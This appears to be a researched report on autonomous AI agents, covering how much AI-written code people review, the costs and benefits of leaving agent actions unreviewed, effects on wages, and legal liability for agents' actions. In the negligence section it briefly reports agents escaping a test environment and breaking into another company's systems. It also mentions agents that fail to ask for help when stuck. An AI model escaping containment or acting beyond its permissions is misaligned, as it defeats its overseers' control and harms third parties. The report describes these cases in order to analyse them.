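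Pull requests labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion than other pull requests of similar size by the same author.

The thinner review did no obvious harm. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. Many of the old reviews may have caught little, in which case dropping them was sensible. But these measures rule out little more than a sudden collapse in quality. They would miss a security hole that nobody has found yet, or code that will be hard to change in two years.

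Public software projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the completed pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers, and found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of pull request, including those with no trace of AI. Heavy use of agents may therefore also be reducing the attention that human-written code gets, though the figures can't establish the cause.

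### From written code to released software

A pull request is only an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures what happens at later stages, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. It covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. A synchronous agent edits files and runs programs while the developer watches. An asynchronous agent works on a task alone and returns a finished pull request.

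The researchers matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. Comparing adopters with current non-users would have been unreliable, because many apparent non-users may use AI without leaving a public trace. The drawback is that anything else that changed during the year could look like an effect of AI. It is some reassurance that adopting either of two ordinary programming products had very little effect in the same test.

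Autocomplete raised the number of commits, which are small saved changes to a program, by about 40%. The increase was 140% with synchronous agents as well, and 180% with asynchronous agents. Each later stage of production gained less.

| Stage | Output with all three generations of tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
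| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

These figures suggest that most of the measured benefit came from tools used under a developer's supervision. Moving from agents that a developer watches to agents that work alone raises commits from 2.4 to 2.8 times the original level, an increase of 17%. For releases, the extra gain may be close to zero. Autocomplete raised releases by 10% and synchronous agents raised them by 20%, which compound to 32%, about the same as the total for all three generations. These comparisons are only suggestive because the estimates come from different groups of developers.

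Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with further effort, such as reviewing code or preparing a release. How much extra code helps depends on how easily it can replace that effort, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. A value of zero means one input can't replace the other at all. They estimate $\sigma$ at 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for that effort.

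Let $\theta$ be the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it receives 1% more from the stage before. If the supply of code became unlimited while effort at the next stage stayed the same, that stage's output could grow at most by a factor of

$$(1-\theta)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and, for illustration, $\theta = 0.5$, the limit is about 1.26, so even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only about 26%. In practice, developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it, which raises the limit.

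The model fits the data, but human review may not be the whole explanation. A count of releases doesn't measure their size, and a team may put three times as many improvements into each one without publishing more often. The 17-fold rise in lines of code could also include a lot of padding, which wouldn't have led to more releases even without review.

Usage data make it harder to believe that release counts miss a large gain. Demirer and colleagues tracked new software in Apple's and Google's app stores, the Chrome extension store, and the download site SourceForge. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, particularly in the Apple and Chrome stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data also exclude software that companies build for their own use, where agents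 could be saving money.

### Profits and work outside software

Surveys of companies cover more kinds of work but measure it less precisely. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which collected 1,719 responses in May and June. Among organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

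Only 37% of respondents said AI had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, down from 39% in the previous survey, according to IT Brief Australia. About 6% credited AI with at least 5% of those earnings and called its effect significant.

The survey is a weak test of whether agents are profitable, because its profit question covers every kind of AI, including chatbots. The growth in agents is also too small to have moved the answer much. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that large organisations supplied 36% of the responses, so a rise of 13 percentage points among them adds fewer than five points to the whole sample. The survey would probably have shown a change if all the organisations behind that rise had newly earned a profit from their agents, but if only half had, the change would have been hard to distinguish from chance.

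Among respondents whose organisations use AI in supply chain management, 41% said it had lowered costs there over the past year, compared with 38% in service operations, 37% in manufacturing and 33% in software engineering. Most of the reductions were 10% or less, and the survey doesn't separate agents from other AI. Agents remain rare in any single function. According to IDM, 12% of all respondents are scaling them in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

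Coding agents are also spreading to other work. Anthropic found that writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20% of Claude Code sessions in seven months. People in non-software occupations had a verified success in 26% of their sessions, compared with 30% for software workers. Neither figure measures whether anyone used the results.

Software is probably the easiest field for giving AI agents independence, because a program can test much of their output. Anthropic leaves open whether other fields will follow, and notes that trust could grow more slowly in law, medicine or finance because of the effort needed to check answers. Review could also become a bottleneck sooner there, since an agent that drafts ten contracts in an hour saves little time if a lawyer must read all ten closely.

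## When does theory favour letting AI work alone, and who benefits?

A lawyer who can't read all ten contracts closely can still read some and let the rest go out unchecked. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, express this choice as a formula. Let $a$ be the share of an agent's actions that nobody reviews, $c$ the cost of reviewing one action, $h$ the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and $b$ a measure of how far errors spread. The average cost per action is

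$$T(a) = c(1-a) + h\,a\,(1+b\,a)$$

The first term is the cost of reviews and the second is the expected harm. The harm rises faster than $a$ because unreviewed actions often build on one another, as they do after the refund agent opens the wrong order.

Raising $a$ slightly saves $c$ in reviews and adds $h + 2bha$ in harm. The total cost is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

$$a^* = \frac{c-h}{2bh}$$

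If $h$ is greater than $c$, the result is negative and the firm should review everything. If $h$ is at most $c/(1+2b)$, the result is 1 or more and the firm should review nothing. With $b = 1.5$, the value Darapaneni and colleagues use in their illustrations, that limit is a quarter of the cost of a review. The table shows three cases in which a review costs $2.

| Expected harm per action | Best share left unreviewed | Cost if the firm reviews everything | Cost if it reviews nothing | Cost at the best share |
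|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.60 (0.8c) | 0.08 | $2.00 | $4.00 | $1.98 |
| $0.80 (0.4c) | 0.50 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $1.70 |
| $0.50 (0.25c) | 1.00 | $2.00 | $1.25 | $1.25 |

In the first case, giving the AI a little independence saves only two cents per action, which hardly justifies the effort. In the second, reviewing half the actions is 15% cheaper than reviewing all of them or none. Partial review can be the best choice only because errors spread. If they don't ($b = 0$), the formula reduces to the rule from the debate over tools and agents, applied to a reviewer who catches every error, and the firm should review either everything or nothing.

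*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) reaches similar conclusions without choosing a particular formula. If the cost and harm curves bend upwards, the best level of automation falls when failures are more likely, more severe or quicker to spread, and rises when oversight costs more.

Darapaneni and colleagues call their formula a conceptual model and say that nobody has measured $h$ or $b$ in a real deployment. They ask readers, as an exercise, to estimate both by logging an agent's actions for a week. They put $a^*$ at 0.78 when the harm is a third of the review cost, but the formula gives 0.67. They also adopt a rule from computer security that a firm should spend at most about 37% of the expected loss on prevention. In the first row of the table, however, the recommended spending on reviews is $1.83 per action to avoid an expected loss of $4.00, which is 46%.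 The security rule assumes that each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before, whereas the formula assumes that reviewers catch everything.

### What the formula leaves out

Real reviewers miss some errors. If they catch only a share $q$ of the harm, and the errors they miss don't spread, the best unreviewed share becomes $(c-qh)/(2bh)$. For the agent in the first row, a reviewer who catches half the harm raises the best unreviewed share from 0.08 to 0.25. Poor review is therefore a reason to review less, though improving the review may be better.

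Rare disasters have the opposite effect, because the expected harm $h$ is an average that a few very large losses can dominate. Suppose the agent in the second row also has a one-in-a-million chance per action of causing a $1 million loss. That adds $1 to $h$, and the best unreviewed share falls from 0.50 to about 0.04. But a firm that logged 10,000 actions would have only a 1% chance of seeing such a loss, so it would probably never learn that its estimate of $h$ was too low. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) lists 31 public losses to show how large the damage can be, including $292 million for the theft of card data from the retailer Target and $2.3 billion for the attack on Change Healthcare, an American payments processor. None of them was an insurance claim about an AI agent, and the list doesn't show how often agents would cause such losses. The formula also treats a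 $1 million loss as equal to a million separate $1 losses, although the single large loss might bankrupt a small shop.

The formula also leaves out what the firm learns from reviews, which is the value of $h$ and whether it has changed since the developer updated the model. A firm that reviews nothing loses this information, so early reviews are worth more than the harm they prevent directly.

A single share $a$ is also too crude, because some actions carry more expected harm than others. Suppose nine in ten refunds have an expected harm of ten cents each and the tenth has an expected harm of $6. Ignoring the spread of errors, the average cost per refund is 69 cents with no review, $2 with review of every refund, and 29 cents with review of only the risky tenth. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) decides separately for each situation the agent may reach, using one cost for passing the decision to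 a person and a penalty for each error the agent makes alone. Darapaneni and colleagues also recommend setting a separate level of independence for each class of action. Both approaches require the firm to know which cases are risky before the agent acts.

A firm also cannot always buy another review at the price $c$. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) treats human attention as a separate budget alongside money and risk. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect human attention to become the main limit on what agents can usefully do. They argue that the cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and falls much more slowly, if at all. The gap should therefore widen as agents take on longer work.

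Suppose the expected harm stays at $0.80 per action while the cost of a review rises from $1 to $2, perhaps because the agent's output has become harder to check. Under the formula, the best unreviewed share rises from 0.08 to 0.50, and the expected loss rises from about 8 cents per action to 70 cents. The firm gives the agent more independence even though the agent is no safer. Having a second AI system do the reviewing would be cheaper, but Catalini and colleagues warn that it may have the same blind spots as the first.

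### Workers and solvers

When many firms decide at once whether to let AI work alone, they change wages and the kinds of work people do. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) studies these effects with a standard economic model of how firms divide up expertise.

Each person in the model has a knowledge level between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems that person can solve. Every job brings a problem of unknown difficulty, and a solved problem is worth 1. People can work alone or join a firm in which "workers" take the jobs and a more knowledgeable "solver" helps when they get stuck. IESE Insight, the magazine of the authors' business school, compares workers and solvers to a law firm's associates and partners. The solver can't write down instructions in advance, because much of what an expert knows is hard to put into rules.

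Asking for help costs the solver time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. If each request takes a share $t$ of the solver's working time and the workers can solve a share $z$ of their problems, one solver can serve

$$n = \frac{1}{t(1-z)}$$

workers. With $t = 0.5$ and workers who solve half their problems, that is four workers. If the solver can handle 90% of problems, the four jobs produce $4 \times 0.9 = 3.6$. Working separately, the same five people would produce $4 \times 0.5 + 0.9 = 2.9$. The firm gains because the solver's knowledge goes only to the problems that need it.

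Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents that all have the same level of knowledge. In one version, which they call autonomous AI, the agents can take jobs themselves as well as advise. In the other, the agents can only advise people who ask, like the refund system that drafts a reply and leaves the clerk to act.

Suppose the AI can solve half of all problems, like the four workers. If it is allowed to take jobs, the solver can replace the workers with four AI agents. An agent working alone would produce 0.5, so renting one costs 0.5. The solver pays 2.0 for the four agents, produces 3.6 with them and keeps 1.6, compared with 0.9 for working alone. The four workers now compete with the agents, so they earn 0.5 each. Before AI, they would also have received some of the 0.7 that the team gained by working together.

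If the same AI may only advise, it doesn't help these four, because they can already solve every problem it can. But someone who can solve a fifth of problems alone could solve half with its advice. The advice is also free, because in the model AI agents outnumber the people who could use them, and the spare agents can't earn anything on their own.

### Who gains

The effect on wages depends on how the AI compares with the people already in each role. Ide and Talamàs call an AI "basic" if it knows about as much as someone who was a worker before AI, and "advanced" if it knows as much as a solver. In their charts, people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and $t = 0.5$, so people who can solve more than about 76% of problems become solvers. The basic AI can solve 42.5% of problems and the advanced one 85%. Solving the paper's equations for these settings gives the following wages.

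| Person | No AI | Basic AI that may take jobs | Basic AI that only advises | Advanced AI that may take jobs | Advanced AI that only advises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves no problems alone | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Solves half | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Solves all | 1.58 | 2.00 | 1.56 | 2.00 | 1.24 |
| Average of everyone | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

A basic AI that is allowed to work alone hurts the least knowledgeable people because the best solvers stop helping people and supervise AI agents instead. Before AI, the least knowledgeable person could ask a solver who could handle 76% of problems, but now has to ask one who can handle 53%. The new solver takes a smaller share of what they produce together, but not small enough to make up for knowing less. People who can solve between 53% and 76% of problems move up from worker to solver.

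An advanced AI instead moves some solvers back to routine work. It gives good advice cheaply, so a person now needs to be able to solve more than 85% of problems to remain a solver. The least knowledgeable people benefit because they can ask the AI for help. With these settings, AI that is allowed to take jobs benefits them only once it can solve about 71% of problems.

The most knowledgeable people do best when AI is allowed to work alone, because it gives them cheap workers. They gain from both kinds of AI in the table, though Ide and Talamàs find that they can lose if asking for help takes too much time or if the AI can solve every problem.

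An AI that only gives advice favours the least knowledgeable because it helps them without competing for their jobs, but it does compete with human solvers. In the last column, about 73% of people rely on the AI and all earn 0.85, while the top wage is lower than it would be without AI.

Total output is always higher when AI may take jobs, since the alternative leaves some AI agents idle. Ide and Talamàs therefore describe a trade-off between output and equality. As the last row of the table shows, output includes what the AI agents earn for their owners. With the advanced AI, people earn 0.71 on average if it may take jobs and 0.87 if it may only advise. The extra output goes to the owners of the computing power. With the basic AI, both output and people's average earnings are higher when it may take jobs.

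### How far the assumptions matter

The results hold only if there is enough computing power to run more AI agents than people can work with, but not enough for people and agents together to do every job. Nobody in the model is unemployed, because there is always another job.

Luis Garicano, the economist who introduced this type of model in 2000, questioned the second condition in a reply at the Bank of Spain, *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (Garicano, 2025). He compares the paper's case with one in which computing power is so plentiful that jobs run out. As long as jobs are plentiful, even an expert AI ends up working alongside people, because computing still has a price and human time is the scarce resource. Once jobs run out, computing is free and the outcome depends on whether AI may work alone. If AI may take jobs, everyone who knows less than the AI stops working, which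 would be 85% of people in the advanced example. If it may only advise, everyone keeps a job and wages move closer together. Ide and Talamàs find the same unemployment in an extension of their own model.

The theory also implicitly assumes that AI agents know when they are stuck and ask for help, but the agents in the OSWorld 2.0 tests often didn't. If the solver has to check every job, and a check takes as long as a request for help, the solver who handles 90% of problems can supervise only two of the AI agents that solve half. The two jobs produce 1.8 and the agents cost 1.0, so the solver keeps 0.8, which is less than the 0.9 from working alone. In this example, the whole gain from supervising agents comes from not having to check their routine work.

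The model also assumes that a failed job produces nothing but does no damage. Suppose instead that each failure costs $d$ times the value of a success. An AI that solves a share $z$ of problems is then worth $z - (1-z)d$ when it works alone. This falls to zero when $d$ is about 0.74 for the basic AI and 5.7 for the advanced one. A firm that paid for its own accidents would stop using the AI at that point. If other people bear part of the loss, the firm may continue, and the market outcome may no longer be efficient. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) argues more generally that the standard proof that competitive markets are efficient still works in an economy with AI agents, but only if somebody prices or governs the costs of delegating to them.

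Ide and Talamàs treat each person's knowledge as fixed, so they leave out how solvers acquire it. Catalini and colleagues argue that people become experts by doing routine work, so automating entry-level jobs means fewer people will later be able to check AI. They also expect senior staff to turn their own expertise into training data for the systems that replace them. If they are right, the gains shown in the table for the most knowledgeable people could shrink over time as fewer people reach that level.

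Real-world knowledge also has more than one dimension. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives the example of a coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer with the reverse scores. The paper's measure of competence penalises a weak skill heavily, so each person scores 1.8 alone, but the two score 5 together. An AI that scored 4 at both skills would therefore outperform either person alone but not the pair.

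Imas and colleagues also allow AI agents to form firms without people. The best size for a firm in their example depends on $y$, a measure of how well its members coordinate:

$$m^* = \frac{1.75}{1-y} - 1$$

At 0.75, the level of their coders and writers, the best firm size is six. At 0.97 it is 57, and above 1 a larger firm is always more productive per member. If AI agents passed 1, firms run entirely by AI could suddenly displace human firms, instead of AI gradually replacing staff inside them. Imas and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, present this as a possible scenario, not a forecast. They note that current AI agents still coordinate poorly, which is consistent with the losses Fu and colleagues found when they divided short tasks among several agents.

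### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Much of the evidence seems to split the way the theory predicts. Most studies of AI advisers find the largest gains among the least skilled. Garicano's list includes a study of 5,179 customer support agents, and another in which GPT-4 improved the work of below-average consultants by 43%. In a third, an AI system that helped taxi drivers find passengers narrowed the productivity gap between drivers by 14%, because only the less skilled benefited.

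These studies measure how well people do their current jobs, so they can't show whether employers will pay workers more or hire as many of them.

Hiring data point the other way. Garicano cites payroll records showing that entry-level roles in jobs exposed to AI fell sharply after 2022, while older workers gained. Another study he cites finds that companies adopting AI cut junior employment mainly by hiring more slowly, while promoting more of their existing staff. Ide and Talamàs would expect both changes from a basic AI that takes jobs, since it replaces some workers and turns others into solvers. An August 2026 update to the payroll research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement.

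The match is weaker than it looks. The decline began when most companies had chatbots, which advise, and very few had agents that could complete a job. American interest rates also rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, which may have reduced junior hiring in the same industries. The data from Claude Code are more relevant because they concern an agent. They show that experts got more work from each prompt than novices did, but they don't include wages. Nobody seems to have compared the pay of similar workers whose employers differed only in whether their AI could act alone.

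### Should policy favour AI that assists?

Some economists want governments to steer AI towards helping workers instead of replacing them. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford made a well-known case for this in his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*. He argued that workers lose bargaining power when machines are built to imitate them, because employers no longer need them, but remain indispensable when machines extend what they can do. He also thought that American taxes encourage too much replacement because they fall more heavily on labour than on capital.

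In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) give other reasons why the market might neglect AI that assists workers. Developers' and employers' incentives can differ from workers' interests, early choices of technology are hard to reverse, and many people in the industry believe in automation for its own sake. The paper considers remedies such as investment in health care and education, changes to the tax code, antitrust enforcement, and property rights for workers over their expertise. MIT's Sloan business school agrees that much corporate use of AI today aims to do existing tasks faster or with fewer people.

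Acemoglu and colleagues define pro-worker technology as technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable. They divide technological change into five types, and the only one they consider clearly pro-worker is the creation of new tasks that need new expertise. Technology that lets novices perform like experts doesn't automatically qualify, because it can make expertise less valuable.

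This conflicts with a simple reading of Ide and Talamàs. AI that only advises helps the least knowledgeable workers most, but it does so by lowering the price of expert knowledge. Whether it is good for workers therefore depends on which workers are considered. In the advanced example, it cuts the top wage from 1.58 to 1.24.

The economist Joshua Gans objects that, after reading the paper, he still doesn't know what pro-worker AI is. He shares its aim of spreading the gains more equally, but a policy needs a test that an official could apply to a product. The same product often assists some workers and replaces others. A coding agent may let one engineer build something that used to take a team, which makes that engineer's expertise more valuable and removes several other jobs.

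Limiting an agent's independence is also a poor substitute for such a test, because it would block some AI that assists people and allow some that replaces them. The refund system that pays claims below $100 only follows fixed steps, yet it replaces the clerk on every routine case. An autonomous agent, by contrast, might do the accounts for a self-employed plumber who could never have afforded a bookkeeper, so nobody would lose a job.

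Another objection is that governments could redistribute the gains from AI without restricting what it does. The advanced example has 2.3 AI agents per person, enough to satisfy the model's condition that agents outnumber the people who can work with them. If the AI is allowed to take jobs, the agents earn about 1.96 per person for their owners. A 22% tax on those earnings, shared equally, would pay everyone about 0.43. The least knowledgeable would then have the same 0.85 as if the AI could only advise, and everyone else would have more.

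That calculation favours the tax because the model fixes the amount of computing power, so taxing it doesn't discourage anyone from building more. It also assumes that governments would keep making the payments. Brynjolfsson's argument about bargaining power applies here, since people whose work nobody needs may find it harder to defend their share.

The owners of the computing power may also live in another country, where the tax doesn't apply to them. In *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work* (2025), Ide and Talamàs model two regions, a richer one that specialises in solving problems and a poorer one that specialises in routine work. They find that banning autonomous AI only in the poorer region does little for its less skilled workers and harms its most knowledgeable people. A likely reason is that firms in the richer region can still use AI for the routine work they used to buy from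 the poorer one.

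## Who is legally responsible for what an agent does?

Governments can ban an AI system in advance, but more often they let companies choose which systems to run and make somebody pay if one causes harm. The system can't pay, because it owns nothing and the law doesn't treat it as a person. The loss falls on the developer, the deployer, the user or the victim, and most of the rules for choosing among them are much older than AI.

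### Negligence

Under negligence law, a person who fails to take reasonable care is liable for the resulting injury. The California Legislature's analysis of a recent AI bill starts from the state's version of this rule, which makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". The victim must show that the defendant was careless, that the carelessness caused the harm, and that harm of that kind was foreseeable.

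American courts sometimes test for carelessness with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which concerned a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard. A defendant who omitted a precaution was careless if its burden $B$ was less than the probability of harm $P$ times the loss $L$:

$$B < P\,L$$

An approval prompt is one such precaution. The formula resembles the one for deciding whether a human reviewer is worth the cost, but a court counts everyone's losses, not just the company's. Suppose a $2 review would prevent a $5,000 loss in one action out of a thousand, and the shop would bear only $500 of that loss. The other $4,500 is externalised harm, which falls on people other than the one who chose how much independence to grant. On average, each $2 review prevents $5 of losses, but only 50 cents of that would have fallen on the shop. The shop would therefore rather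 skip the review, and a court could call that careless.

Courts generally ask whether the defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. This weakens a deployer's defence that nobody could have predicted what its agent did. A shop that gives an agent a payment tool can foresee a payment to the wrong person, even if it can't foresee the agent's reasoning. Well-known accidents weaken the defence further. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A developer would now struggle to call such a break-in unforeseeable.

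Agents make it harder for a victim to prove what caused the harm. An agent given the same goal twice may act differently, so running it again proves little. Unless the deployer logged each tool call, nobody may be able to tell whether the error came from the model, the harness or hostile text in an email. Even a complete log can't show whether a clerk who had already approved two hundred actions would have refused the next one if asked.

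The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), came from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. A page the chatbot linked to ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He won C$650.88 in damages, plus interest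 and fees.

The Air Canada chatbot case is weak authority for the broader claim that companies are legally responsible for whatever their agents do. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, the airline offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked, and the chatbot only gave information.

California has since barred a version of Air Canada's argument by statute. AB 316, signed in October 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law defines AI to include systems with varying levels of autonomy, so it can cover a fixed workflow as well as an agent loop. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office linked the law to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm (*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability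 for AI harm*, 2025).

AB 316 lets defendants keep their other arguments, including those about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Courts will therefore have to make a fine distinction between a deployer's barred claim that the agent did it alone and the permitted claim that nobody could have foreseen the agent doing it. The shop can also blame the developer's model, and the developer can blame the shop for switching off the approval prompts. The law creates no new duty of care, so a victim must still prove negligence or some other wrong. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense*, a law-firm commentary, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right.

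### Product liability and the European rules

A victim who can't prove carelessness may be able to prove a defect. In principle, manufacturers are liable for injuries from defective products even if they were careful. American courts have disagreed over whether software counts as a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would settle the question for AI. In his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compared AI to a toy car. If the car breaks and injures a child, the parents can sue its maker.

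The bill, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, would require a plaintiff claiming defective design to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. With an agent, the alternative might be the same model with an approval prompt before each payment. A court could then find that the agent's excessive independence was the defect. Rival products would be evidence that such an alternative is reasonable, since some browser agents ask before a checkout and others don't.

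The bill assesses the design at the time of sale or distribution. This suits a toy car better than an agent, because a deployer may build the agent's harness, connect new tools and remove the approval prompts months after the developer supplied the model.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive addresses some of these changes. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Software counts as a product, including AI that customers use online. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when deciding whether it is defective, and manufacturers can be liable for defects that arise from their own later updates. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. The court then presumes it unless the manufacturer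 rebuts the presumption. This helps most with agents, because outsiders find their behaviour hard to reconstruct.

But the directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. A shop whose agent pays $500 to a stranger has no claim under it, and neither does a job applicant an agent unfairly rejects.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have covered some of those cases. Under certain conditions, courts could have presumed that a defendant's breach of duty had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so each country's own negligence law still governs such claims.

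The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, but it doesn't compensate victims. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to approve every action. The oversight must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. An agent that only handles refunds would probably not count as high-risk.

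These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The delay also affects compensation. Under the new product liability rules, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question. Victims can't use a breach of the oversight duties to trigger this presumption until those duties apply.

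### Can software act on somebody's behalf?

In law, "agent" has long meant a person who agrees to act for another, the principal, and under the principal's control. If a shop's purchasing manager orders 500 blenders, the shop has to pay for them. The manager has actual authority to do whatever he reasonably believes the shop wants. He has apparent authority if something the shop said or did leads the supplier to reasonably believe that he may place the order. The shop may therefore have to pay even if it had privately told him to order no more than 100.

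Actual authority is hard to apply to software because the test depends on what the agent believes. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the law, treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it. Apparent authority is easier to adapt because it depends on what the outsider believes. If a shop's agent offers a customer a $50 voucher under the shop's name, she may reasonably believe the offer comes from the shop. A $20 limit on vouchers, set in harness instructions she can't see, wouldn't make her belief less reasonable, but the offer of a $5,000 voucher for an $80 blender probably would.

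A contract can also be enforceable under American law even if no person reviewed it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which almost every state has adopted, allows programs to form contracts for the people using them. Users therefore generally can't get out of a purchase just because their agent made it on its own.

An agent's autonomy could matter more when the agent harms a stranger. Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, but usually not for those of independent contractors, who choose their own methods. A deployer might argue that an agent that picks its own steps is like a contractor, but the comparison fails on the point that matters most to the victim, who can sue a contractor but not a program.

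*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, concerns whether a software supplier is its customers' legal agent. Derek Mobley alleges that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than a hundred jobs, and that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let him proceed on the theory that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting or advancing applicants. She distinguished software that applies an employer's criteria by rote from software that takes part in the decision. She dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally. The remaining claims were for disparate impact, which requires an unequal effect but no intent. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants over 40 to join the age claim.

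These early rulings addressed whether the allegations could support a claim, not whether the software discriminates. They also did not make a program a legal agent, because the alleged agent is Workday, a company. They do suggest that a supplier can face more legal risk when its software acts more independently. The more of the decision the software makes, the easier it is to argue that employers delegated that decision to the supplier.

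### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Claims of negligence or disparate impact don't depend on intent, but the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, applies to whoever "intentionally accesses" a protected computer without authorization. In 2026 a federal appeals court had to decide who accesses a website when an AI agent visits it.

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can shop for its user. In an October letter, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity had disguised Comet as Google Chrome and, within 24 hours of being blocked, had released a version that got past the block. Amazon sued in November, with a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). In that case the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that a website could revoke an outside company's access even if users had shared their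 passwords with that company. In March 2026 the district court applied this rule to Comet and ordered Perplexity to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied the rule to AI agents before.

The Ninth Circuit set that order aside on 4 August 2026. Its reasoning depended on how the assistant works, as Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* describes. The user's browser communicates with Amazon. The assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives directions for navigating the site, but those servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's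 favour, because Amazon's theory could have exposed ordinary users to prosecution.

The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the CFAA and a similar California law. The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions "in other contexts, including tort claims" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). A tort is a civil wrong such as negligence.

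Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* infers from the decision that a developer isn't automatically responsible for an agent merely because it built the agent and supplies instructions. EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief supporting Perplexity, thinks the court got both the law and the technology right. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's post, is less sure what the decision will lead to. He expects courts to examine exactly what a provider does for its users, and to treat the provider as the legally relevant actor if it crosses some line that nobody has yet defined. He also asks whether Amazon could now sue the users.

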